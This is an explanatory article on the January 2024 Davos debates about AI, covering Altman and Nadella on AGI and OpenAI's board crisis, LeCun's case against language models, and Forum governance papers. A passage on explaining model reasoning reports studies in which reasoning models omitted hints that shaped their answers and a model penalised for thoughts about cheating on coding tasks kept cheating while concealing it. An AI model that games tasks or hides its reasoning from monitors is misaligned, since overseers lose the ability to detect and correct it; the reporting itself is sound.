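# The AI debates at Davos in January 2024: Sam Altman, Satya Nadella, Yann LeCun and political leaders

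## What was the January 2024 Davos meeting, and how did the press report it?

The World Economic Forum held its 54th annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, from 15 to 19 January 2024. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, came up in almost every part of the programme. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, attended for the first time. Other speakers on AI included Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor; Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta; Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission; and Li Qiang, premier of China. They disagreed about how soon machines might match human abilities, which dangers deserved attention and who should make the rules.

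The World Economic Forum is a private foundation based near Geneva. Klaus Schwab, a German engineer and business professor, founded it in 1971, at first to introduce European managers to American methods. About 1,000 large companies now provide most of its money. It has no authority over governments, and its annual meeting issues no binding decisions. Governments have occasionally made deals there, as Greece and Turkey did in 1988, but the Forum describes the meeting as a "place for open and constructive dialogue".

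The World Economic Forum's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024), the press release announcing the meeting, put expected attendance at more than 2,800 leaders from 120 countries, including over 60 heads of state or government and an estimated 1,600 business leaders. Labour, religious and non-governmental organisations together would send a little over 40, so business leaders would outnumber them by nearly forty to one. "Rebuilding Trust" was also the theme of the week. AI was the third of four priorities the Forum set under that theme, alongside security, growth and jobs, and climate. Its full title, "Artificial Intelligence as a Driving Force for the Economy and Society", seems to take for granted an economic and social role for AI that participants had come to discuss.

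AI had risen quickly to that position. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks before the previous Davos meeting. The Washington Post's *The Davos Elite Embraced AI in 2023. Now They Fear It* (2024) called ChatGPT the "breakout star" of that meeting. It said leaders had marvelled at the chatbot's ability to write code, emails and speeches. In November 2023, countries at the British government's AI Safety Summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, a commitment to build a shared understanding of AI's opportunities and risks. The same month, OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within days.

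The speakers repeatedly used four terms. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, though the speakers did not agree on a definition. Alignment means making an AI system act according to intended values and goals. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

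### Official sessions and side events

A remark that a newspaper reports as made "at Davos" may come from the World Economic Forum's own programme or from an event someone else hosted nearby. The official programme took place mainly in the Congress Centre and included more than 450 sessions and workshops, according to IT-Online. The Forum planned to livestream over 200 of them. It also publishes software-generated transcripts of some sessions and asks readers to check them against the audio.

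Companies and media outlets rent shops along the Promenade, the main street, and hold events of their own. Axios House and Bloomberg House belonged to news organisations. AI House stood 750 metres from the Congress Centre. Its organisers included the German firm Merantix, the AI centre of the university ETH Zurich, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the Emirati company G42, according to Cyber Valley's *Join the global forum for AI progress at AI House Davos*.

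These are the dated sessions that matter most for the arguments about AI:

| Date | Session | Setting | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Special addresses | Official | Li Qiang; Ursula von der Leyen |
| 16 January, 15:00 | The Expanding Universe of Generative Models | Official | Yann LeCun, Daphne Koller, Andrew Ng, Kai-Fu Lee, Aidan Gomez |
| 17 January | Lunchtime interviews | Axios House | Sam Altman; Alex Karp of the software company Palantir; Eva Maydell of the European Parliament |
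| 17 January | Joint interview | With *The Economist* | Sam Altman and Satya Nadella |
| 18 January | Technology in a Turbulent World | Official | Sam Altman, Jeremy Hunt (Britain's finance minister) and others |
| 18 January | Salesforce lunch | Side event | Sam Altman; later the musician Will.i.am |

Nadella also had his yearly conversation with Schwab in the official programme. Altman appeared at Bloomberg House with Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. LeCun debated AI safety at a side event with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

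Journalists ran many of these sessions. Fareed Zakaria of CNN moderated Altman's official panel. The reporter who moderated the debate between LeCun and Tegmark then wrote it up for Semafor. Axios (2024) reported on its own lunch, which the chipmaker Qualcomm sponsored. Qualcomm's chief executive had a speaking slot there and said that AI models would soon run on phones, PCs and cars. Quartz (2024) sent out a newsletter whose writer was chairing an official panel on AI infrastructure that morning. Running sessions gave reporters access they would otherwise have lacked, but it also meant that some of the coverage came from people with an interest in the event having gone well.

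### What the Forum itself published

The Forum had launched the AI Governance Alliance, a group of companies, governments and experts, in June 2023. The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance* gives the group's size as over 250 members from more than 200 organisations. On 18 January the alliance released three briefing papers, which it had prepared with IBM Consulting and Accenture.

The most technical paper, the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), concerns foundation models, large general-purpose models that other firms adapt for their own products. Because one company often builds the model and others adapt it, a fault in the original can affect all of those firms and their users. The framework therefore recommends adding safeguards as early as possible, which software engineers call "shifting left". While building a model, developers should attack it to find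 its weaknesses ("red teaming") and use people's ratings of its answers to steer its behaviour. When they release it, they should document how they made it and restrict what others may do with it. Firms that adapt it should watch for declining performance and consider marking its output with hidden patterns that software can detect.

One reason for the early start is cost. Where the law lets people demand the removal of their personal data, for instance, a developer may have to retrain the whole model to comply. The alliance acknowledged that its remedies have limits: red teaming may miss dangers nobody has thought of, and users can strip out hidden marks or paraphrase the text.

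The World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024) advises executives to judge each proposed use separately, by its effect on the business, the organisation's readiness and the investment it needs, and to start with small, simple cases. The next step it recommends is to weigh job losses, energy use and "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce in a confident tone. Clerical work, traditionally done by women, was the most exposed to automation. Most of the examples are success stories, such as an expenses assistant at the card company Brex that fully handled 51% of card payments. IBM's consultants helped write the advice, and IBM sells help with adopting AI, which may explain the choice of examples.

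For the wider debate, the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024) is the most useful of the three because it lays out two disputes that ran through the whole week. The first is whether policy should concentrate on existential risk or on present harms. Those who put existential risk first argue that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems, while their critics call this speculation that draws money and attention away from harms researchers can already study. The second is whether models should be open, so that outsiders can download and modify them, or closed, so that only the developer has them. Open release spreads access and lets more people look for flaws, but it also makes misuse easier and repairs harder. Closed models are easier to fix but concentrate power in a few firms. The alliance took no side in either dispute. Semafor reported that the audience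 at a Politico debate in Davos favoured open models at the start and closed ones by the end.

The alliance asked for international coordination, compatible technical standards and flexible tools such as "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under supervision. It also wanted poorer countries to have a say in the rules as well as access to the products. It cited a 2023 study of 193 countries in which 114, almost all of them in the Global South, had no national AI strategy. In its release, the World Economic Forum (2024) also called for better data, more access to computing power and more local training.

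The papers' weakness is that few people would object to anything in them. They set no deadlines and don't require anyone to act, and each carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of the Forum or its members. The working group on governance included employees of Microsoft, Google and Meta as well as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A group this mixed could probably agree on little more than a list of arguments.

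### Three accounts of the week

The Washington Post reported a change of mood. "Last year, the conversation was 'gee whiz,'" Chris Padilla, who handles government affairs for IBM, told the paper, adding that people now wanted to know the risks. The Post cited misinformation, lost jobs and a wider gap between rich and poor countries, and contrasted these risks with "far-off fears of the technology ending humanity".

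There was decent evidence for this. Viola Amherd, the Swiss president, had called for global governance of AI and warned of disinformation in a year of many elections. The International Monetary Fund had just published a study in which it expected AI to worsen inequality. Altman told the Axios audience that he, too, was nervous about elections. Whiting (2024), in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, collected remarks by ten leaders for the Forum's own website, and six of them talked about jobs, skills or unequal access.

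The claim that the mood turned from wonder to worry is less well supported. It rests heavily on Padilla, whose employer had covered the streets with advertisements for trustworthy AI, and the Post offered no count of sessions or survey of delegates for either year. Its headline says the elite fear AI, but the article describes "tremendous excitement" about the economic potential. The leaders were also less "aligned in their anxieties" than the paper suggested. Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization, said he did not expect an "employment apocalypse", and Gita Gopinath of the International Monetary Fund thought that about half of the workers exposed to AI would benefit from it.

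Speakers also still talked about human extinction. Zakaria opened Altman's panel by saying that one of the two things most people worried about was that AI would "end humankind as we know it". António Guterres, secretary-general of the United Nations, spoke of an "existential threat" from "the runaway development of AI without guard rails". Whole sessions at the side events were about the subject, including the debate between LeCun and Tegmark. Imagination in Action's *World Stage* also lists a panel with LeCun, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Daniela Rus, and Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. The Post mentioned that Tegmark spoke at AI House but not what he argued. Its article came out on 18 January, the day of Zakaria's panel, and may have been published too early to cover that panel.

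The Associated Press focused more on the spectacle. Chan and Keaten (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’*, called AI "easily the biggest buzzword" of the meeting and described Altman's "rock star crowds", the letters "AI" all along the Promenade and a giant wall of AI-generated art in the Congress Centre. These details show how much attention AI was getting, but they are weaker evidence of why, since companies had paid for much of the display and the same shopfronts had advertised cryptocurrency a few years earlier.

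Chan and Keaten quoted the political leaders at some length but gave much less room to the scientific dispute. LeCun appears at the end, under a joke heading, answering a moderator's question about "infinitely conversant sexbots". They include his reply that a small number of private companies should not control AI, but omit his case against today's language models and do not mention Tegmark. Their story also includes a figure that fits poorly with the Post's picture of general alarm. In a survey of 4,700 chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, 14% thought generative AI would force them to lay off staff.

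Quartz looked for dissent and found it at the Salesforce lunch. Altman, the surprise guest, told the audience that the cost of intelligence might fall by a factor of a thousand or a million, giving every child a personal tutor and everyone better healthcare. Will.i.am followed him on stage and complained that his foundation could raise money more easily for AI than for "HI", human intelligence. Quartz concluded that leaders had spent the week discussing AI's potential without examining why investment in machines came before investment in people.

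That was a fair question, but Quartz based its contrast of "two very different visions" on one lunch and two speakers. Will.i.am was hardly an opponent of AI. Semafor reported that he introduced an AI chatbot that week as the co-host of his radio show. He didn't dispute Altman's forecast, and he himself predicted that products would soon be smarter than the people using them. He objected to where the money went. The article leaves out the people in Davos who did dispute such forecasts, especially LeCun.

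A second Quartz piece, the last of its coverage, was more sceptical about the business case. It compared the excitement about AI with the craze for "big data" around 2010, which faded partly because many firms never put their records in order. The piece conceded that AI had far wider support among established companies than cryptocurrency ever did, but said many of them still had the same messy records.

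## What did Sam Altman and Satya Nadella say about AGI, safety and OpenAI's board crisis?

At Davos, Altman said he expected artificial general intelligence fairly soon, but his view of how much it would matter changed depending on what he was asked.

### A quiet arrival for AGI

At Bloomberg House, Altman said AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future". He added that it would change both the world and jobs "much less than we all think", as CNBC Africa (2024) reported.

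Altman explained why in the interview that he and Nadella gave *The Economist*. In remarks that VentureBeat (2024) quoted, he said AGI would be a "surprisingly continuous thing", with a better model every year. People would "freak out for two weeks" and then go back to their lives. The blog post *And will it double IT spend to 10% of the World GDP?* quotes his example. If GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could do 10% of human tasks, which he thought was probably too high, the question was whether GPT-5 could do 12%, 15% or 20%. On this view, nobody would notice the day AGI arrived, because each model would do only a few more tasks than the last.

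That is a reasonable argument about how fast AI will change the world, but Altman used it to support a conclusion about how much. If each new model does more of the world's work than the last, the total change could be enormous even if no single year comes as a shock.

Altman also said that nobody agreed any more on what AGI meant. But according to VentureBeat, OpenAI's charter defined it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and left the board to decide when the company had built one. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Zanny Minton Beddoes, *The Economist*'s editor-in-chief, asked Altman and Nadella whether this worried them. Altman replied that the clause gave the board "a moment to reconsider" and that he hoped to keep selling products. He may have been right to play down AGI as a milestone, but he was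 also playing down an event that could end his main investor's rights to later technology.

Altman's forecasts at Axios House were more practical. According to Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024), he said his top priority was the next model, probably GPT-5, and that people might soon ask an AI to summarise their most important emails. He also expected AI to vastly speed up scientific discovery, though not in 2024, and called this "a big, big deal". That is hard to reconcile with his prediction that the world will change much less than people think.

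### Did Altman call the fears "overblown"?

CNBC Africa reported that Altman said fears of AGI dramatically disrupting the world were overblown, though "overblown" was the reporter's word. OODAloop's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says human-level AI is coming* repeated the word. Davies (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls firing saga 'ridiculous'*, wrote of a "softer tone on AI dangers".

On the official panel, Zakaria asked Altman why people like Elon Musk, who feared that AI might come to rule humanity, were wrong. "I don't think they're guaranteed to be wrong," Altman answered, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He said it was easy to imagine AI having "massive effects on the world" and that "it could go very wrong". He also said it was good that people were afraid of the downsides. CNBC Africa and Davies quoted other remarks from this panel but not these.

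Still, his tone had changed. In February 2023 he had written that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world". Later that year he signed a letter on the risk of human extinction, as Popular Science's *Sam Altman* pointed out. The headlines conflated the belief that AGI will probably arrive without much upheaval with the belief that it isn't very dangerous. At Davos, Altman held the first belief but rejected the second. He didn't explain how "massive effects" fit with "much less than we all think", and Zakaria didn't ask him to.

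### The case for releasing AI step by step

Altman's first reason for thinking OpenAI could manage the danger was "iterative deployment", which means releasing each model instead of working in private until the company has something far more powerful. He called this the only way to do it. It lets people get used to the technology while it is still weak, gives governments time to write rules, and helps developers find and correct mistakes.

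Altman said OpenAI had made "massive progress" between GPT-3 and GPT-4 in getting a model to follow a set of values, but he considered choosing those values harder than the engineering. He had told Axios that future products would answer differently for users with different values, which would make a lot of people uncomfortable. A country that wanted gay people killed would be "well out of bounds", but he would accept some views he personally disagreed with. He didn't say who should decide the cases in between. On the panel he said only that companies had to find a way to get society's input.

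Altman conceded that today's alignment techniques probably wouldn't work for much more powerful systems and that "we're going to need to invent new things".

This concession removes much of the support that GPT-4 had just provided. The remaining argument is for iterative deployment, which works only if mistakes show up early and people can repair them. If one model were far more capable than the last and did irreversible harm, later releases could not undo it. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on Altman's claim that progress will be continuous. It also ignores competition, since every release gives rivals a reason to hurry and so reduces the time that institutions are supposed to gain. Developing AI in secret has a drawback too, because nobody outside the company would have any practice in dealing with it.

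The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Altman told Zakaria that OpenAI didn't need the paper's articles, because no single source made much difference. Zakaria replied that a model still has to learn from somebody's work. Altman expected future models to learn more from less data and wanted new ways of paying the people who supplied it. But he had admitted to Axios that OpenAI couldn't avoid training on Times articles, because copies were all over the web. When Axios asked if he would build a model from licensed and public-domain material alone, he said he wished he had an easy answer.

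Marc Benioff, who runs the business-software company Salesforce, gave the panel its most quoted line: "We don't want to see an AI Hiroshima." He did not explain how such a disaster might happen. He had just told the audience that Salesforce's AI had helped a Gucci call centre raise revenue by 30%. His more concrete worry was that AI could be unreliable. At dinner the night before, an AI had wrongly told the table that one of his guests sat on a hospital's board. He wanted the industry to work with regulators early because of what had happened with social media.

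### Can a model explain its own reasoning?

Zakaria also asked whether people would simply have to trust a "black box". Altman answered that he couldn't inspect the 100 trillion synapses in Zakaria's brain either, but he could ask for an explanation and decide whether it sounded reasonable. He said AI systems would be able to give the same kind of explanation.

Part of this came true quickly. From late 2024, companies released "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether those steps show what actually produced the answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently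 because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported somewhat more encouraging results in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Reading a model's chain of thought helped them catch it cheating on programming tasks. But when they penalised the model for thoughts about cheating, it often kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

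Altman was right that explanations would be useful, but his test was too weak, because an explanation can sound reasonable and still omit the real cause. He came close to describing this problem when he told Zakaria that the hardest case was a system that is right 99.99% of the time, "and you let your guard down".

### Why did OpenAI's board fire Altman?

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fortune, 2023). Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit within hours. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave too, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned five days after the firing, as *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) recounts, and most of the old directors left.

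In Davos Altman told Bloomberg that his firing had caught him off guard, and he dismissed further questions as "soap opera". When Zakaria raised the firing with 42 seconds of the panel left, Altman said OpenAI had known its board was too small and too inexperienced, but had neglected the problem in a wild year. He also explained the crisis as "a microcosm" of the stress that would rise as the world got closer to AGI. He said everybody's character gets "plus 10 crazy points" with every step towards very powerful AI.

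The board was small, with six members after Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March 2023, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. Sutskever and the three independent members made a majority of four. A larger board might have hesitated to remove Altman, but the board's size doesn't explain why those four wanted him gone.

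The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust" and concluded that the old board had stated its reasons accurately. It found that concerns about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development had not prompted the decision. These findings count against both Altman's account of people cracking under the strain of approaching AGI and Axios's report that the tensions came from a debate over growth and guardrails.

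WilmerHale also found, in Altman's favour, that the directors had rushed, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, from a committee of the board that had taken over when Altman returned. The summary shows that the directors meant what they wrote about his candour, but it doesn't settle whether they were right.

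*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports the account Toner gave that May. She said Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied outright, and that the board learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's, he lied to other directors to try to get her removed. She denied that a technical advance had frightened the board.

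More testimony came in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Altman blamed "misunderstandings". He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

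None of these witnesses was neutral. Toner had lost her seat, and Murati and Sutskever had founded rival companies. But Sutskever had also backed Altman's return, and he put his own stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had good reason not to damage the company. It matters more that the accounts agree, and that Sutskever had spent months collecting evidence before the firing. His complaint was about honesty and management, although he did connect it to AGI. Republic World quoted him as saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

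KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't show who was right about November 2023. On the evidence so far, Altman's statement in Davos about the board's size was true, but he left out the reason the board had given for firing him.

### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

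The crisis had also exposed Microsoft, which had reportedly invested over $13 billion in OpenAI and, according to The Economist (2024), held an exclusive licence to its technology. When Bloomberg's Brad Stone asked whether Microsoft relied too much on a partner with different goals, Nadella replied that Microsoft was very capable of controlling its own destiny, according to *Microsoft moves toward reducing dependence on OpenAI*. He said he had "no issues with any structure" at OpenAI, according to South China Morning Post's *Davos 2024* (2024). He wanted stability and had no interest in a board seat, and said "we definitely don't have control", according to ITPro's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft and OpenAI have a “pro-competition partnership”*.

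He had reason to stress that last point, because British and EU competition regulators were examining the partnership and Microsoft had just gained a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board. The November crisis had also shown how much influence Microsoft could have without any votes. In court in 2026, Nadella denied having demanded Altman's return and described the job offers as contingency planning. Whatever their purpose, the offers put the old board at risk of losing almost all of the company's staff.

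### Nadella on science, growth and rules

Nadella's conversation with Klaus Schwab, which the World Economic Forum also transcribed, was mostly about what AI could do. He was most excited about science, and hoped AI could fit 250 years of chemistry into 25. Microsoft and an American national laboratory had just produced a battery that needed 70% less lithium. Nadella credited MatterGen, a model that invents new materials, but according to Microsoft's own announcement, software had instead screened about 32 million candidate materials and narrowed them down to 18 for the laboratory to consider.

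Albert Bourla, head of the drug company Pfizer, gave Zakaria's panel a similar example. He said that with AI, chemists had designed 600 molecules instead of making 3 million, and that the chemistry for Pfizer's Covid pill had taken four months instead of the usual four years. In both cases, AI sped up the search for a promising substance, but a faster search does little to shorten the long testing that a battery or a drug then needs.

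Nadella said that after inflation there was "no economic growth in the world", and he set a target of 2 to 3%. *Microsoft's CEO on AI and limiting 'unintended consequences'* (Letzing, 2024) rightly narrowed this claim to the developed world, since the International Monetary Fund estimated that global growth was already about 3% in 2023. Nadella argued that AI would resemble the personal computer more than the mobile phone. Email and spreadsheets changed how companies worked, and productivity rose, whereas phones mainly changed what people consumed.

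Schwab asked whether governments should regulate the models themselves or their uses, and Nadella said "both ends". For uses, he wanted health rules to cover AI in healthcare, financial rules to cover AI in finance, and so on. He included deepfakes and bioterrorism here, as "here and now" problems. For models, he raised the possibility that AI might start improving itself and "we lose control", and he wanted safety rules in place before anyone used large amounts of computing power to build such a system. This was a significant concession from a company that sells computing power, because it means regulating AI before there is a product.

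He was less convincing on how easy this would be. He told Schwab that nothing could outstrip people's ability to govern it, which is hard to reconcile with a risk of losing control. He also said officials in every capital were discussing much the same solutions, moments after Schwab pointed out that Europe and the United States were taking different approaches.

### Would AI really change jobs so little?

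In the IMF study *Gen-AI* (2024), Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated that about 40% of jobs worldwide were exposed to AI, and about 60% in rich countries. "Exposed" means AI could do or help with many of a job's tasks. They then asked how much each job would still need a person. A judge, for instance, might work faster with AI but would still have to decide the case, whereas a company might replace a telemarketer with AI. In rich countries, roughly half of the exposed jobs stood to gain, while the other half faced weaker demand, lower pay or less hiring.

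In *Different views*, Ivison contrasted Altman's optimism with the IMF's caution. The two don't directly contradict each other, since the IMF didn't forecast how many jobs would disappear, but it is hard to expect little change when the IMF's figure covers 40% of the world's jobs. Altman himself told Zakaria that everyone's work would move to a "higher level of abstraction", with people deciding what to do and using AI to do it. Julie Sweet, head of the consulting firm Accenture, offered a reassuring precedent. Thousands of her employees had once tested computer systems by hand, and although that work had almost disappeared by 2015, the firm had grown from 500,000 people in 2019 to 740,000. But a growing company can absorb such losses more easily than a whole economy.

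The evidence by late 2026 was worrying but not conclusive. Axios reported that November that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US had found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. Companies had mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause. It is unlikely to be the only one, because white-collar employment began falling in April 2023, when few companies were making serious use of generative AI.

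### Where Altman stood by late 2026

For a while Altman kept to his Davos position, repeating that AGI would bring "surprisingly little" social change, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. He conceded more about jobs. Fortune (2025) quoted him saying on television in December 2025 that jobs might change over "pretty fast", though he had no doubt that people would find new ones. *Sam Altman* (2026), a CNBC interview from June 2026, was headlined "People are right to be anxious about AI".

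In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development. Axios reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei had also asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman said the work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press.

This was partly consistent with what he had told Zakaria, since gradual releases were also meant to give society time to adapt. But in Davos he had trusted the releases to provide that time, and by supporting a slowdown he accepted that they might not.

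## Why did Yann LeCun think human-level AI was far off and fears of extinction misplaced?

Altman's forecast of AGI fairly soon assumed that language models would keep improving every year. But on 16 January LeCun told an official panel, "There's no question it is saturating," referring to the LLM approach, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He argued that companies had used nearly all the public text on the internet, and that a small child learns from far more data than that.

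LeCun's opinion carried weight because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, for his work on neural networks.

### How much data does a child see?

Developers trained the largest models of the time on about 10 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. At 2 bytes per token, that makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. LeCun said a person would need 150,000 to 200,000 years to read that much text, which is about right at eight hours a day.

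He then did the same calculation for a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. Multiplying 16,000 hours by 3,600 seconds an hour and 20 million bytes a second gives about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 58 times as much as the text. LeCun rounded this to 50.

When LeCun repeated the calculation in Davos a year later, the gap had almost vanished, because he used a lower estimate for visual data and the models had grown. In the transcript in dig.watch's *Debating Technology* (2025), he assumes one byte a second for each of the million fibres in each optic nerve, a tenth of his earlier figure.

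| | Text | Child's vision | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ | 20 MB a second = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 58 |
| January 2025 | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ | 2 MB a second = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 |

LeCun concluded both times that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI. The ratio was 58 in one case and 1 in the other, so his conclusion can't depend much on it.

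The main objection is that bytes don't measure useful information. By LeCun's 2024 figure, a child who stares at a wall for ten seconds takes in 200 megabytes and learns almost nothing. The sentence "unsupported objects fall" is under 30 bytes, but it sums up something babies need about nine months to work out, as LeCun told the panel. Children born blind receive much less sensory data and still grow up intelligent.

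One could reply that repetition helps, because a learner who sees thousands of things fall can discover the rule without being told. LeCun also had a better argument than counting bytes. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast, he said most human knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world and never gets written down. That may well be true, but a byte count doesn't show what text leaves out.

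LeCun told the panel that data wasn't really the obstacle, since people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. "How do we get machines to learn from video?" he asked. "We don't know."

### Predicting that the pen will fall

LLMs can predict the next word because a language has a limited number of words, so they can give each one a probability. But a video has too many possible next frames to list. LeCun had spent nine years trying to make machines predict video and said it still didn't work.

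The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, offered the example of dropping a pen. People can't say exactly how it will tumble, but they know it will fall. A system that has to predict every pixel must also predict the tumbling, which is close to impossible. LeCun wanted a system to turn each image into an abstract representation that keeps the important facts, such as where the pen is, and drops the rest. It would then predict the next representation instead of the next image. (Such a system would throw away most of the bytes he had just counted.)

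The next step is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A machine with a good world model could plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing one that leads to its goal. LeCun called this "objective-driven AI". The plan would also have to satisfy built-in guardrails, so a household robot would reject any route if its model predicted that it would knock somebody over.

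In 2025 LeCun argued that this would be safer than an LLM. Developers can only train an LLM to behave, he said, and users can get around that training by asking for things it didn't cover. He said users couldn't get around guardrails built into the planning itself by changing the prompt.

LeCun said that objective-driven AI "doesn't work yet". Even if it did, the system could choose a harmful plan that passed every guardrail if the designers failed to rule out that kind of harm or the world model failed to foresee it. A better planner would also be better at finding such plans. LeCun told the Forum's interviewer that these systems "would be controllable, safe", a strong claim about a design that nobody had built.

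### How the other panellists replied

The rest of the panel mostly accepted LeCun's account of what LLMs lacked but not his view that they were saturating. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese AI company 01.AI, had opened the discussion by saying that progress would slow a little but was "definitely not at the plateau". After LeCun argued for world models, Lee joked that "Yann is always right" and called world models a great project for researchers. Meanwhile, Lee said, companies could make a lot of money from LLMs and patch their faults, for instance by connecting them to a search engine so that they made fewer things up.

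Daphne Koller, founder of the drug-discovery company Insitro, thought video wouldn't be enough. She said babies learn about cause and effect by doing things and seeing what happens, so machines would need to run experiments too, from dropping a pen to putting five chemicals into a cell. LeCun answered that a few simple robots already had world models of this kind.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, agreed that the current method wouldn't get to AGI. But he didn't think the obstacles were insurmountable, and had already said "we're not done with scaling". He was more worried about finding people to teach the models. Anyone could once improve a model by correcting it, but developers now needed mathematics students, then people with doctorates, "and then who?" He proposed letting models learn from trial and error in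 the real world.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, made the suggestion that has held up best. He said LLMs were bad at multiplying large numbers, but so are people who have to do it in their heads. He thought a model would do much better with the equivalent of pencil and paper. He also expected "agents" that would work on their own for half an hour.

### Did LeCun dismiss the risk of extinction at Davos?

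At Davos, LeCun dismissed fears of extinction only by implication. Nobody on the official panel asked him about extinction, and he didn't bring it up. When the Forum's interviewer asked for the most pressing ethical concerns, he talked about deepfakes and who would control AI. He expected assistants to become smarter than people eventually and thought this might bring "a new renaissance for humanity".

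LeCun took part in a debate at AI House, also on 16 January. Lakera's *AI Safety Unplugged* (2024), a short summary of the debate, lists the other speakers as Tegmark, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of Cohere and David Haber, co-founder of Lakera, an AI security company. It quotes LeCun as saying that "we're nowhere near human-level intelligence" and that he would be happy to see "something as smart as a cat" by the end of his career. The summary does not record LeCun dismissing the risk of extinction outright, or Tegmark warning of it. Tegmark predicted a "year of fakes" in which deepfakes would disrupt elections, and Haber wanted the public to talk more about "100% certain risks".

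LeCun made his blunt dismissals on other occasions. At a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Nine days later, he and Tegmark took opposite sides in a public debate on whether AI research posed an existential threat. The Hub interviewed both men for the debate. In October 2024, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea was "complete B.S."

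### Does distance from human level answer the worry?

LeCun's remark about cats is an argument against the view that AGI is just around the corner, but it doesn't address worries about what happens when AGI arrives. LeCun said in Paris that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people. He wasn't sure how far off that was, and he told the Davos panel that the breakthroughs he was waiting for might take one year or ten.

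LeCun compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. He was right that it is hard to design safety features for a machine that doesn't exist. But engineers made jet engines reliable partly by learning from failures, and people who fear extinction are worried about a failure that nobody would survive to learn from.

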